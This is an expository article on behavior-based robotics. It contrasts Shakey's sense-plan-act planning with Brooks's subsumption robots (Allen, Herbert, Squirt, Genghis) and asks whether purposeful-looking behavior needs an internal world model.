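# Behavior-based robotics and apparently purposeful behavior without internal world models

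## Robots that plan, robots that react, and what is in dispute

Behavior-based robotics builds robots from many small control programs, each of which links sensors to motors and produces a behavior on its own, such as turning away from a wall. Several laboratories took it up in the mid-1980s. In 1986, Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) introduced the best-known version, the subsumption architecture, in which simple sensor-driven layers run side by side. Brooks and his colleagues gave their robots no central planner or central model of the surroundings. The robots still explored rooms, followed people and looked for soda cans, and anyone watching would have found it natural to say what they were trying to do.

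Researchers have disagreed ever since about how such behavior arises and how far it can go without a model of the world. Their disagreement is hard to understand without knowing the older design that Brooks was arguing against.

### Sense, plan, act

Erann Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* describes the view, dominant in artificial intelligence until about 1985, that a mobile robot needed systems for sensing, planning and execution. The sensing system turned raw sonar or camera readings into a model of the world, the planning system used that model and a goal to work out a plan, and the execution system carried out the plan. Information flowed only in that direction. This design is usually called sense-plan-act. Executing a plan was much like running a computer program, which is easy compared with writing one, so researchers put nearly all their effort into modeling and planning.

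The classic example of a robot that plans is Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. Shakey was a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera, an optical range-finder and touch-sensitive "cat whiskers". It received commands by radio from a large stationary computer and operated in a few rooms furnished with big painted boxes and wedges. The computer held a description of those rooms in formal logic, with separate statements for facts such as the coordinates of a box, which two rooms a door joined, the robot's heading and the probable error in that heading. In the experiments that *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reports, the description began with 170 statements.

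Those statements covered only the present. To predict the results of actions, the computer also needed a table of the robot's possible actions. The entry for going through a door listed what had to be true beforehand (the robot is in the first room, next to the door, and the door is clear), which statements to delete afterwards (the robot's old position and room) and which to add (the new room). A program could use the statements and the table to work out what would be true after an action the robot had not yet taken. Together they were a *world model* in the strict sense, meaning stored information that can be used to predict what state will follow from a given state and action. Gat and Brooks often use the phrase more loosely for any stored description of the surroundings, which causes some of the disputes about world models. *Planning*, in the strict sense, means choosing actions by comparing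 their predicted results before acting. Shakey's planning program, STRIPS, did this by searching for a sequence of actions whose predicted end state made the goal true.

In one of Nilsson's tasks, the experimenters typed an English instruction to block a particular door of one room (the "clock room") with a particular box. STRIPS produced a five-step plan: go to the door of the neighboring room, go through it, cross to the next door, go through that into the clock room, and push the box into place. A supervising program, PLANEX, then ran the steps one by one. The neighboring room was a "mystery room", whose contents the model listed as unknown, so Shakey took a television picture before crossing it. The experimenters had put a box in front of the far door, which blocked the planned route. Vision routines located and measured the box, named it and added it to the model. PLANEX then found that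 the same general plan would work with different doors. Shakey went through a third room and entered the clock room by the door that it then blocked.

The experimenters then set a new task, clearing the door that the unexpected box had blocked, and STRIPS reused four steps of the first plan in the second. A machine is *taskable* if it can take on a new task like this without anyone rewriting its program.

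### How the design fails

Gat identifies two standard difficulties. The first is that planning takes time, and the world may change so that the finished plan no longer fits. According to Brooks in *New Approaches to Robotics*, robots of this family often take one to five minutes or more to complete one pass through the cycle, which is long enough for someone to move a chair. The second difficulty arises during execution, when a step turns out differently than expected and the robot carries out the later steps anyway, in a situation they weren't intended for. Gat calls the result "running researcher syndrome", after the sight of someone chasing a robot to reach its emergency stop button.

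The second complaint does not quite fit Shakey. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recall in *STRIPS, a retrospective* that the state of the world after a real action often differed from the predicted one, which is why they designed the execution monitor. After each step, the monitor checked whether the goal already held. If not, it worked backward through the plan to find the latest step whose requirements were true at that moment. If it found none, it called for a new plan. Shakey could therefore skip steps that luck had made unnecessary and repeat steps that had failed. In the retrospective *Shakey*, by Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), Peter Hart, another of the robot's builders, describes this error recovery as critically important. Running on blindly is thus a fault of unmonitored execution, which a planning robot can avoid.

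The first complaint is harder to answer. Fikes and Nilsson say that STRIPS assumed that only the planned actions changed the world and that those actions took effectively no time. Shakey's model also depended on no new object turning up anywhere except in the mystery room. These assumptions held because people had arranged the rooms to suit them. Brooks lists bare floors, evenly colored and carefully lit walls, dark baseboards to mark where wall met floor, and blocks with a different color on each face so that the camera could find the edges. Brooks had a rival approach to promote, but Hart describes the rooms in much the same way and attributes the arrangements to the robot's limited sensors.

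Gat traces both difficulties to stored information that no longer matches the world. *Internal state* is anything a machine stores that affects what it does later, from a single bit or a timer to a full map. World models and plans are both internal state. So is the marker that keeps the robot's place in the plan, and it depends on an unstated assumption, since being at step four makes sense only if steps one to three worked.

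### Storing less

One drastic way to keep a robot from acting on an outdated map is to do without a map. A *reactive controller* chooses each action from current sensor readings, with little or no memory, and can respond as fast as its sensors deliver readings.

The drawback is that it depends entirely on those sensors. Gat's example is a robot that steers by ultrasound. If the sound strikes a smooth wall at an angle, it can glance off, so that no echo returns and the readings show open space where the wall is. A purely reactive robot may then drive into the wall. A robot that had recorded the wall a moment earlier would do better to treat it as still there.

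Gat sorts robot software on a scale that runs from no stored state, to state that records the past, to state that predicts the future. The ultrasonic robot that hits the wall sits at the bottom, the one that remembers the wall sits in the middle, and Shakey sits at the top. A robot's position depends much more on what its stored information is about than on how much it stores. A detailed record of every corridor a robot has visited is memory of the past until some program uses it to work out what would happen if the robot turned left. Shakey's table of actions was short, but it puts Shakey at the top because it was about the future.

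The word *representation* causes more confusion than any of these, and the claim that a robot works "without representation" is unclear unless the writer defines the word. In the broadest sense, a representation is something internal that stands for something in the world, so the remembered wall counts as one. Other writers reserve the word for symbols that a central program can look up and recombine, like Shakey's statements about boxes and doors. Brooks attacks representation in this second sense. In the same article he reports that the newer robots use representations, expectations, plans and goals, but not central symbolic ones.

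### A snail's journey

Systems at the bottom of the scale can do more than one might expect. Jonathan Connell, who built MIT's can-collecting robot, gives the example of a coastal snail that feeds on algae growing on rocks near the waterline. He postulates that the snail has a few simple reflexes. It climbs, and it crawls away from light. When it is upside down, a reflex to crawl toward light overrides the one to avoid it. When it dries out, it stops, and this overrides all the other reflexes.

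The snail starts on the sea floor, a short way from the shore. It avoids light, so it moves toward the rocks, which are darker than the sand around them, and begins to climb. If it comes to a deep notch in the rock face, it moves into the dark interior, then climbs the back wall and onto the ceiling, where it hangs upside down. A snail that always avoided light would stay in the notch, but this one moves toward light when it is upside down, so it crawls out over the lip and continues up the face. It climbs past the waterline until the air dries it, and stops in the band of rock where its food grows.

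This snail does not store the position of the feeding area, the route to it, or the fact that notches exist. Its reflexes respond to slope, brightness, which way up it is, and whether it is wet, all of which it can sense on the spot. The steps of its journey follow the order in which it meets those conditions on that shore. If the algae grew well below the waterline, the same reflexes would carry the snail past its food.

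Connell's reflexes are enough to produce the snail's journey, but that does not show that living snails have only these reflexes. The close fit between the reflexes and the shoreline also needs explaining. Natural selection presumably produced it in the snail, while an engineer has to produce it in a robot. Brooks describes work by Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling in which the programmer wrote the robot's goals in a formal language and a compiler turned them into a network of logic gates. The finished circuit did no symbolic reasoning about those goals as it ran, because the programmer and compiler had done much of the work beforehand.

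Rosenschein and Kaelbling also concluded that an observer may legitimately speak of such a machine's beliefs and goals. Here, *goal-directed appearance* means behavior, such as the snail's or Shakey's, that an observer naturally describes as aimed at an outcome, whatever produces it.

### The ant on the beach

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave the best-known argument against reading too much into apparently purposeful behavior. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon describes an ant walking home across a beach, angling up a steep ridge of sand and detouring around a pebble. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, yet has a sense of direction. A friend shown an unlabeled sketch of it might take it for the track of an expert skier or of a boat beating upwind through shoals. Simon attributes the path's complexity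 to the surface of the beach. A different small creature with the same home would trace much the same line, and so might a machine with a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle.

Simon offers this as an empirical hypothesis, to be tested by whether simple properties account for what ants do. His ant is more capable than the snail because it has a general sense of where home lies, but it cannot foresee obstacles, so, he remarks, it is easily trapped in deep detours. Simon then makes the same claim about human beings, with two qualifications. He limits it to thinking, and he proposes to count a person's memory more as part of the environment than of the person. The second qualification makes the claim depend heavily on what one counts as part of the agent.

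Machines of this kind already existed when Simon wrote, and Simon mentions them. In 1949 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter demonstrated two electromechanical "tortoises", each with two vacuum tubes, a light cell and a touch switch. They wandered in the dark, drove toward moderate light, veered away from bright light, and ignored light while butting their way around an obstacle. Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* prints Walter's operating notes in full. The notes describe a tortoise that gradually pushed small obstacles out of its way until they sometimes seemed to stand neatly against the wall, which Walter attributed to interacting reflexes. Walter also credited the tortoises with a "memory" of an obstacle that lasted about a second, but Holland finds no unequivocal evidence of it in the surviving photograph.

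The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg carried the idea further in 1984 with a series of thought experiments. In *Planet Braitenberg*, Smart (2020) counts them as a milestone in the study of intelligent behavior. One imagined cart has two light sensors and two motors. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, the cart turns away from lamps. If the wires cross, it speeds toward them. Braitenberg observed that people will call the first cart a coward and the second aggressive. Yet the builder knows that "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put there ourselves" (quoted in Swarthmore College, *Cogs1 Spring 2007*, 2007).

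### Two questions

The snail and the carts make it hard to argue that purposeful-looking behavior must depend on a world model. But the snail makes only one journey, on one kind of shore. Shakey, though slow, found another route when a box blocked its path, and then took on a task nobody had given it before. One open question is how much modeling purposeful-looking behavior requires, and whether the answer changes as the behavior becomes more varied or the goals less fixed.

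The other question is whether combining reactive parts can produce foresight or only more reactions. None of the snail's reflexes would bring it to its food alone, but together they do. An engineer can keep adding reflexes to a machine, letting some override others, and so give it more behaviors. It does not follow that the machine will ever compare outcomes before it acts.

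## How three layers of simple machines make a robot explore

Brooks first tried adding reflexes this way on a robot called Allen. It was round, about 17 inches across and 30 inches high, and rolled on three wheels that steered together. It carried a ring of twelve sonar range-finders and two television cameras. Most of its computing ran on a separate workstation designed for the programming language Lisp.

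With all its software running, Allen headed for the far side of a room, going around people who stepped in front of it and squeezing between obstacles. If a wall stopped it, it sat still for a few seconds and then looked for somewhere else to go. Brooks's *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986) describes the software in enough detail that a reader can trace each of these actions to the parts that caused it.

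### Eight levels of competence

A sense-plan-act robot could not run until every stage of its software existed. Brooks split the software by what the finished robot would do. He listed eight levels of competence, starting from zero:

- Level 0: avoid touching things, whether or not they move.
- Level 1: wander about without hitting anything.
- Level 2: explore, by heading for distant places that look reachable.
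- Level 3: build a map and plan routes from place to place.
- Level 4: notice changes in the fixed surroundings.
- Level 5: reason about identifiable objects and do tasks that involve them.
- Level 6: make and carry out plans that change the world.
- Level 7: reason about how objects behave, and adjust plans accordingly.

Each level includes the ones before it. A *layer* is a group of simple machines that together add one level. Brooks built layer 0 as the complete control system of a working robot, debugged it thoroughly, and never changed it again. Layer 1 could then read signals inside layer 0 and replace some of them with its own, while layer 0 kept running as before. Allen had layers 0 and 1 and a partial version of layer 2.

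### Modules and wires

Brooks calls the simple machines modules. Each is a *finite state machine*, a device that is always in one of a short list of states and moves between them by fixed rules. Sixteen states were more than enough for any module on Allen. Brooks added timers, as well as registers to hold data such as a heading. Depending on its state, a module sends a message, changes a register, tests a condition to pick its next state, or waits for a message or a timer.

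The layer 1 module Avoid is typical. It waits until it receives both a force and a heading. It combines them, stores the result in a register, and tests whether the result is large enough to act on. If it is, Avoid sends a motor command. Either way, it then goes back to waiting.

Modules communicate only by short messages along fixed wires. The receiving end of a wire holds one message at a time, so a new message overwrites any that the module hasn't yet read. The sender gets no acknowledgment. Brooks reports that messages were lost quite often, which did little harm because the robot's modules mostly needed just the latest reading. The modules also share no memory. One module can use what another has stored only if a wire carries it between them, so the design has no obvious place for a central map.

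Some wires let one module interfere with another. *Inhibition* blocks a module's outgoing messages for a set time. *Suppression* blocks a module's usual incoming messages for a set time and delivers its own message in their place. A higher layer takes control of a lower one in these two ways, without having to notify it.

These set times affect how the robot behaves. An earlier version of the paper, Brooks's *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1985), prints the full code. In it, one heading from layer 2 blocks layer 1's random headings for 15 seconds. Layer 1 produces a heading every ten seconds, and layer 2 can block them all by sending one message every 15 seconds. But if layer 2 broke down, its last message would keep blocking layer 1 until the time ran out. The laboratory later shortened suppression and inhibition to two ticks of a module's clock, or 0.08 seconds on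 most of the robots (Brooks, 1990, *Elephants Don't Play Chess*). A higher layer then had to send messages continuously to stay in control.

### Layer 0: keeping clear of things

Layer 0 has six modules. *Sonar* takes the twelve range readings, discards the invalid ones, and turns the rest into a small chart of each obstacle's direction and distance from the robot. In the 1985 code it makes a new chart every second.

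Two modules use the chart. *Collide* checks for anything dead ahead and sends a halt signal if it finds something. It sends the signal even when the robot is standing still, though the signal then has no effect. *Feelforce* treats each obstacle as if it pushed the robot away with a force inversely proportional to the square of the distance, and adds the pushes together. If the combined push exceeds a threshold, *Runaway* sends a command to move in its direction.

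*Turn* and *Forward* operate the motors. Turn rotates the robot on the spot to the commanded heading and passes the command to Forward, which drives the robot forward and stops early if Collide sends a halt signal. Turn ignores new commands until Forward signals that the motion is over.

With only this layer running, Allen moved into a large empty space and stayed there until something approached. Then it moved away, in several hops if necessary. Brooks found that two people working together could herd it almost anywhere, including through doorways and between rows of disk drives, because it backed away from whatever was nearest. None of the six modules had a destination or could tell a person from any other obstacle.

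### Layer 1: wandering

Layer 1 adds two modules. *Wander* produces a random heading about every ten seconds. *Avoid* treats that heading as a pull on the robot, adds the push that Feelforce has already computed, and sends the combined direction to Turn. Avoid's command suppresses any command from Runaway.

An example with made-up constants shows how the forces add up. Suppose the heading pulls the robot east with a force of 1.0, and each obstacle pushes it away with a force of 1 divided by the square of its distance in meters. One obstacle is 2 meters to the east and another is 1 meter to the north-east.

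| Influence | East | North |
|---|---|---|
| Pull of 1.0 toward the east | +1.00 | 0 |
| Obstacle 2 m east, pushing west with 1/2² = 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Obstacle 1 m north-east, pushing south-west with 1/1² = 1.0 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Sum | +0.04 | −0.71 |

The two pushes use up nearly all of the eastward pull, and what remains points almost due south, so the robot turns south.

Suppose the robot rolls 1 meter that way and then receives another heading to the east. Both obstacles are now farther away and push more weakly. The same calculation gives about 0.71 east and 0.36 south, so the robot turns back toward the east, still heading slightly south. After two steps it is on its way around the obstacles. Avoid computed only two separate directions, each from the readings at that moment, though an observer would describe the result as a detour.

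The exact law of repulsion does not matter much. In the 1985 version, the force fell off as the fifth power of distance, so near obstacles counted far more than distant ones. With the same two obstacles, that law also sends the robot mostly south, about 70 degrees south of east. Brooks says the robot could work with a wide range of force laws and badly calibrated sonar because Collide was always there to halt it if Avoid's sum sent it too close to something.

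Layer 0 keeps running under layer 1. Feelforce feeds both Runaway and Avoid, and Collide's halt signal reaches Forward as before. The physical robot tended to overshoot a little and end up close enough to an obstacle for Runaway to react. An onlooker would have seen that Allen no longer stayed in an open space but repeatedly set off in some direction after a few seconds.

### Layer 2: going somewhere

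Layer 2 gives the robot targets. Its *Status* module tracks whether Turn and Forward are busy and, after each motion, reports how far the wheels have rotated the robot and how far they have moved it. *Whenlook* monitors the busy signal. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, Whenlook inhibits Wander to keep the robot in place and triggers *Look*.

The look module starts a search for a corridor of free space, rejects poor candidates, and sends out an acceptable one as an angle to turn and a distance to travel. Brooks intended the search to use both cameras, but the camera module was unfinished, so Allen searched with its sonar. The sonar version usually picked the most distant point in the room.

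*Pathplan* receives the angle and distance and sends headings to Avoid. These headings block the random ones from Wander, and Avoid bends them away from obstacles as it did Wander's. The robot therefore does not go exactly where Pathplan directs it, so Pathplan needs information about where it actually went. *Integrate* supplies this by adding up the motions that Status reports.

Suppose the target is 5 meters to the east and, after some dodging, the reported motions add up to 2 meters east and 1 meter south. The target is then 3 meters east and 1 meter north of the robot, so Pathplan's next heading points about 18 degrees north of east. When the running sum is close enough to the target, Pathplan stops sending headings.

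This is how Allen could go around a person who stepped in front of it and still reach its destination. Avoid has no target of its own, and Pathplan receives no information about obstacles. Pathplan subtracts the distance covered from the target distance and points the robot along the remainder, so despite its name it does not plan in the strict sense.

Adding a layer sometimes had more side effects than the general description suggests. In the 1985 version, layer 2 took control through a module called *grabber*, which halted the robot and blocked several signals in the lower layers while the readings settled. Brooks notes that this left the robot unable to avoid approaching objects for two seconds. In the 1986 version, Whenlook blocks only the wandering, and Runaway can still move the robot while layer 2 looks for a corridor.

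Brooks also did not always follow the rule that a finished layer never changes. In 1985 he was unhappy that a module in layer 0 had an output that only layer 2 used, which means he had designed the bottom layer with a later one in mind. By 1986 he had also split layer 0's single motor module into two, Turn and Forward.

### A target behind a wall

When the sonar misses a smooth wall, layer 2 may pick a target on the far side. If the wall is treated as a single obstacle straight ahead, the constants above give a push of 0.25 at 2 meters, 0.64 at 1.25 meters and 1.0 at 1 meter, where it cancels the pull. The avoid machine ignores any result so small that the motion would take less than a second, so the robot stops slightly before that point. Brooks describes it as sitting still, "defeated by the obstacle".

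Roboticists call such a position a *local minimum*. The name comes from picturing the forces as a landscape in which obstacles are hills and the target is the lowest point. A ball rolling downhill can come to rest in a hollow before it reaches the target.

A stronger pull brings the robot closer to the wall, but never all the way. A pull of strength *p* balances the push at a distance of 1/√*p* meters, so a pull of 4 brings the robot to half a meter from the wall and a pull of 16 to a quarter of a meter. In *A Mobile Robot Project* (1985), a working paper from before the robot ran, Brooks wrote that this would make it hard for a robot to connect itself to a charging station, since its sonar would register the station as an obstacle. He considered programming the avoidance module to recognize the station, but that would have meant rebuilding and retesting a module that already worked. He preferred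 to add a docking module that would set a series of targets with increasingly strong pulls, then suppress the avoidance module and drive the last stretch itself.

In a footnote to the same working paper, Brooks calls local minima a bug and says that a more competent global planner would have to fix it. The 1986 robot escaped them much more simply. When Whenlook detects that the robot has been idle for a few seconds, it resets Pathplan and Integrate, which discards the old target and the record of progress toward it, and starts a new search. Look supplies a new target, and the robot drives toward it.

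To an observer, Allen has tried to get somewhere, given up and changed its mind. Whenlook, however, has no input that distinguishes failure from success. It responds in the same way when the robot is idle because it has arrived. Nor does any module keep a list of targets that did not work, so a second search from the same spot could produce the same unreachable target. (Connell later described how robots of this kind get caught in loops and dead ends.)

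The 1985 code had no Whenlook, so a stall would have ended differently. After sending a heading, Pathplan waits for Integrate to report motion before sending another, and Integrate reports only when the robot has moved. If Avoid issues no command, both modules stop sending messages. Once the upper layer's 15 seconds of suppression ran out, a random heading from Wander, in the lower layer, could reach Avoid and move the robot. Integrate would then report the motion, and Pathplan would resume sending headings.

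### How well it worked

Brooks ran the software both on Allen and on a simulated robot. Allen spent a few hours wandering around a cluttered laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, moving or fixed. Brooks adds that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow, and that a fast enough object or a crowded enough room might have caused a collision. With layer 2 running, the robot detoured when people walked in front of it but still reached its original target, even when it had to squeeze between closely spaced obstacles.

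The simulation included some of the faults of real hardware. Simulated sonar beams bounced off several walls or never returned, and each turn and forward motion was off by up to 5 percent in either direction. Brooks replaced the corridor finder with a module that supplied two exact corridors. The robot followed both, going around a square obstacle on the way, and then returned to wandering.

The robot did not reach the targets exactly, and it could not detect how far off it was. If it turns 5 percent too far on a 90-degree turn, it will be about 30 centimeters to one side after 4 meters, and Pathplan will still register the target as reached. The real robot had the same weakness, since its wheels could slip without changing the reported motion. But Whenlook resets the running sum at the start of each search, so these errors build up only within a single trip.

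These tests are good evidence that a few small modules can keep a robot from hitting things in ordinary rooms with people in them. Nobody had rearranged these rooms for the robot, whereas the Stanford researchers had rearranged Shakey's. The tests are weaker evidence about exploring, because Brooks doesn't report how many trips Allen attempted or completed, or compare it with a robot of another design in the same rooms. He also argues that the lower layers would keep the robot behaving sensibly if a higher one failed to produce results in time. That follows from the wiring, but he describes no test in which he disabled a layer.

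Allen also had an easier job than Shakey. A person could not ask it to fetch a box or block a door. The simulation showed that layer 2 would accept a target from any module that expressed it as an angle and a distance, so an engineer could choose where to send the robot, but that was the only kind of task it could be given.

### What Allen stores

Much of what Allen stores lasts only briefly. The chart of obstacles covers what the sonar has just detected, and the next chart replaces it. Once the robot has passed a table, no module holds any record of it. Allen also stores timers, the last message on each wire, and each module's state, such as Turn's state of waiting for a motion to finish. This is enough for layers 0 and 1, which together make up a reactive controller.

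Layer 2 stores two things for longer. Pathplan holds a target for the length of a trip, and Integrate holds the running sum of the robot's motion since the search that produced the target. These give the top layer a goal and an estimate of its progress. Without them, Allen could not return to its course after going around someone, because its sonar readings alone do not indicate where it was heading.

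The chart, the target and the running sum are all representations in the broad sense, but not in the narrower, symbolic sense. In 1990, Brooks himself used the phrase "internal representation" for the repulsive force that Allen assigned to each sonar return. The target can even be mistaken, as when the corridor it stands for is really a wall. Allen then has the same problem that Gat found in planning robots. The mistake causes less damage on Allen because the lower layers do not rely on the target to avoid the wall, and because Whenlook discards the target after a few seconds of idleness.

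Allen also has no world model in the strict sense. Its closest thing to a prediction is Avoid's test of whether a motion would take less than a second. The test concerns only the length of the robot's own next move, and Avoid never compares one move with another. Brooks writes that layer 1 plans ahead a little to avoid collisions, meaning that Avoid adjusts the heading before the robot gets close enough for layer 0 to react.

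### The levels above exploration

Levels 3 to 7 in the 1986 paper call for maps, routes, identifiable objects and plans, and Brooks includes the "crucial importance" of map making among his starting assumptions. The paper therefore does not argue that robots should do without maps. In *A Mobile Robot Project*, he had set out to build "a consistent and accurate world model". He also guessed there that a house cat performed at about the level of noticing changes in its surroundings, one step after building a map.

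In the working paper, Brooks also objected to mapping everything on a single coordinate grid, because errors in measuring the robot's motion add up. After a few legs of a journey, the robot might be unable to tell whether its latest path had crossed an earlier one, but a grid would require it to record an answer anyway. He proposed storing places and the links between them, with each link labeled by the measured distance and its likely error, so that the map would contain only what the robot's measurements supported.

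Allen did not get such a map. Flynn and Brooks (1987) report in *MIT Mobile Robots* that the group noticed how simple the modules of the first three layers were, paused before adding more levels, and turned to building the same kind of control system directly into the hardware of other robots. Brooks later argued against central symbolic representation in general. Allen is limited evidence for that argument, because its builders stopped just before the level at which they had expected it to need a map.

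## The case that the world can serve as its own model

In the years after Allen, Brooks came to argue that robots could do without a central map. His slogan was "the world is its own best model". In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, he argues that the world is always up to date and contains every detail there is to know. A robot that senses the right things often enough can get a fact from the world when it needs one, instead of looking it up in a stored description.

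The slogan uses "model" loosely. Sensors register how things are now, and a robot can find out from the world what an action would lead to only by trying it. Brooks's case therefore depends on how much a robot can do by acting, sensing the result and quickly correcting itself.

### What it costs to keep a model

Sensor readings always contain errors. Brooks argues in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* that these errors become a serious problem mainly when engineers try to build a model from the readings. Suppose a robot's sonar measures a box at 2 meters, the robot drives forward 1 meter according to its wheels, and the sonar then measures a box at 1.2 meters. The sonar may have been wrong either time, the wheels may have slipped, someone may have moved the box, or there may be two boxes. A program that keeps a model has to choose an explanation, or at least weigh the possibilities,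 before updating the model. If it gets this wrong, later plans will contain the error. A program that turns the robot away from anything closer than half a meter doesn't need to determine which explanation is correct.

In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) mentions a failure of this kind in the Stanford Cart, an early robot that, like Shakey, planned its path inside a model. Although almost nothing around the Cart moved, it worked so slowly that the sun's angle changed during a run, and the moving shadows confused the program that estimated the robot's position. Brooks says Allen outperformed the Cart on comparable tasks with much less computing. He gives no figures, and the two robots had different sensors, so this is only weak evidence about the value of models.

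Brooks also doubts that any one description of the world would suit every task. In a standard puzzle for planning programs, a monkey has to reach some bananas by moving a box and climbing onto it. The usual description lists the box, the bananas and what is above what, but it would be useless for deciding whether the bananas are rotten. Brooks considers a complete description beyond the technology of the time, and he questions what a robot would do with one. Some program would still have to read it and decide how to act, so the original problem of building an intelligent creature would remain unsolved.

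Even robots with models relied on direct sensing for much of their work. Shakey's planner treated an action such as pushing a block as a single step that would succeed. Brooks points out that the programs carrying out those steps were fast loops between sensors and motors, with no explicit world model. They coped with objects that were not quite where the model placed them and with blocks that slid unexpectedly. An older example is the first computer-controlled mechanical hand, which Heinrich Ernst built in 1961. Ernst's programs specified how the hand's sensor readings should change, and the hand moved until they did. Because the sensors indicated where the block was, the computer did not need to store its coordinates.

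Brooks wanted engineers to design whole robots this way. He suggests defining wall following as keeping the readings of three sonars, pointing front right, right, and rear right, within certain ranges. Engineers would normally define it as staying within a certain distance of a wall. Under Brooks's definition, the engineer has to show that the robot's response to any acceptable set of readings will lead to another acceptable set. This requires considering every arrangement of the surroundings that could have produced the first set. The uncertainty remains, but the engineer deals with it once, during design, so the robot does not have to calculate it while moving.

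These arguments are strong against a detailed central model that a program must keep entirely correct, but weaker against remembering a few useful things, such as the smooth wall in Gat's example that sonar can miss.

### How Herbert picked up a can

The most ambitious test of Brooks's approach was Herbert, a robot that Connell programmed for his doctoral thesis. Its job was to wander through offices, take empty soda cans from people's desks and bring them back. It ran more than 40 behaviors, small programs that each produce one kind of action, on 24 slow onboard processors.

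The robot Brooks describes had thirty infrared sensors that detected nearby obstacles. A laser system produced a depth image every second, covering a 60-degree view in front of the robot out to about 12 feet. The arm ended in a two-fingered hand with several simple sensors, including an infrared beam between the fingers.

Collecting a can involved these steps:

| What the sensors register | What the robot does |
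|---|---|
| Walls and furniture nearby | Wanders, follows walls and avoids obstacles |
| A shape like a soda can in the depth image | Turns and drives until the arm is in line with the can |
| The wheels are not turning | Starts searching with the arm |
| A can close to the hand | Moves the hand until there is a finger on each side of the can |
| Something breaks the beam between the fingers | Closes the fingers |
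| The hand has grasped something | Pulls the arm back |

The arm's programs monitor the wheels and start the search when the wheels are still, without a message from the program that finds cans that the robot is in position. A separate grasping reflex closes the fingers whenever something breaks the beam, without a command from the programs that position the hand. Brooks reports that the modules that generated behavior did not communicate with each other inside the robot. Each received signals from sensors and sent commands to a network that resolved conflicts and drove the motors.

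Herbert did not store the sequence in the table, though it looks like a plan. The steps usually happened in that order because each one created the physical condition that triggered the next. Connell's snail reaches its feeding place in much the same way, but it depends on the layout of the shore, while Herbert produced many of its cues by moving.

This arrangement let Herbert take advantage of luck. If a person put a can between its fingers, the can broke the beam, the fingers closed and the arm pulled back, just as if the robot had found the can itself. Shakey's monitoring program could also do so, but only by comparing the state of the world with a stored plan. Herbert stored no expectations, so it had nothing to compare or revise. Brooks adds that the robot could respond just as easily to bad luck, such as an object approaching on a collision course.

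The physical cues also replaced some memory. Herbert did not need to record that it had reached a desk, because its wheels were still, or that it had found a can, because its hand held something. These cues can mislead, because the wheels can be still when there is no can in front of the robot, and a beam between two fingers cannot distinguish a can from a coffee cup. Herbert's design works to the extent that, in ordinary offices, the robot stops in front of cans and the objects it grasps are cans.

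### What Herbert's record shows

Brooks credits Connell with demonstrating each main part of the job. Herbert avoided obstacles, followed walls and recognized objects shaped like soda cans fast enough to act on them. Fifteen of its behaviors drove the arm to search for a can in front of the robot, locate it and pick it up. They did this on a wide variety of cluttered desktops, although no program had a model of any desktop. Brooks does not report how often Herbert succeeded or failed in these demonstrations.

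Gat, writing in 1998, is much less positive about the whole task, calling Herbert very unreliable and saying there is no record of it ever completing a can retrieval flawlessly. But he describes its abilities as impressive even by the standards of the late 1990s, and says no later robot with a subsumption architecture had matched them.

The two accounts are compatible. If each of the six steps in the table worked 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all six would work on the first try only about 53 percent of the time. The real success rates could have been much lower, and Herbert also had to bring the can home. Requiring a flawless run is a little harsh for a machine designed to recover from mistakes. If the fingers missed a can, for example, the beam would remain unbroken and the arm could keep searching. It is unclear from Gat's statement how often Herbert delivered a can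 after fumbling. Still, Herbert's job was to deliver cans, and demonstrations of the separate parts do not show that it could do so regularly.

Herbert's hardware also left little room for a central model. Each link between its processors carried at most ten 24-bit messages per second, or 240 bits per second. A depth image had 256 by 32 points, so sending even one bit per point would have taken about 34 seconds. Connell's group instead built a special shared memory that let four processors work on the images. Brooks acknowledges that such limits influenced the group's designs. The robots had to carry all their computers and batteries, and the group wanted programs simple enough to turn directly into silicon chips. Herbert is therefore good evidence that a machine can find and grasp cans without a central model, but it doesn't show whether a model would have made the machine more reliable.

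### Hiding, walking and following

Other robots from the same laboratory did simpler jobs with much less machinery. Squirt weighed about 50 grams and measured a little over a cubic inch. It had one motor, a light sensor and two microphones, and Brooks reports that its entire control program took up 1,300 bytes.

Squirt's first layer moved the robot in a spiral until its light sensor registered darkness, then stopped it. The robot drove straight when its motor ran forward, and a clutch on the rear axle made it turn when the motor ran backward. Alternating the two produced the spiral.

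The second layer became active once the robot was in the dark. It compared the times when a sound reached each microphone to determine the sound's direction. After a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, it suppressed the first layer and drove Squirt straight toward where the last noise had come from. When a timer ran out, the first layer took over again, and if the robot was in the light, the robot began to spiral in search of a new dark spot.

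Over time, Squirt moved closer to wherever people were active, hiding near them and coming out only when they had gone quiet. An observer might well describe it as curious but timid. The robot had no stored picture of the room or of people, but it had to store the direction of the last noise for several minutes, because by the time it moved, the noise had stopped and it could no longer get the direction from the world. This stored direction is a representation in the broad sense, since it stands for a place where something happened.

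Genghis was a six-legged walking robot weighing about a kilogram, with 12 motors. Its builders added abilities one layer at a time. The first layers made it stand up and then walk without sensors. Later layers used force measurements to adjust to rough ground and lift the legs over obstacles. A tilt sensor switched off some of the adjustment when it wasn't appropriate, and two whiskers triggered the legs to lift earlier. The last layers used heat sensors to make the robot walk only when a person was present, and then to follow that person, steering by changing how far the legs on each side swung back.

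A more conventional controller would store the position of the robot's body, calculate where the body should go next and work out each leg's movement from that. Brooks says that Genghis had no central record of its body, or even of each leg. Different parts of the network controlled the motors of a single leg. Walking resulted from many direct connections between sensors and motors, together with the way the legs met the ground.

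Brooks reports that Genghis walked successfully over rough ground and followed cooperative people. He believes its distributed control made it robust, but he doesn't compare it with a robot that had the same legs and a central body model. Genghis does show that this kind of walking doesn't require a body model. Following a person is also easier than it looks, because the person continuously supplies the direction and the robot doesn't have to predict where they will go.

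### Purpose as something the observer adds

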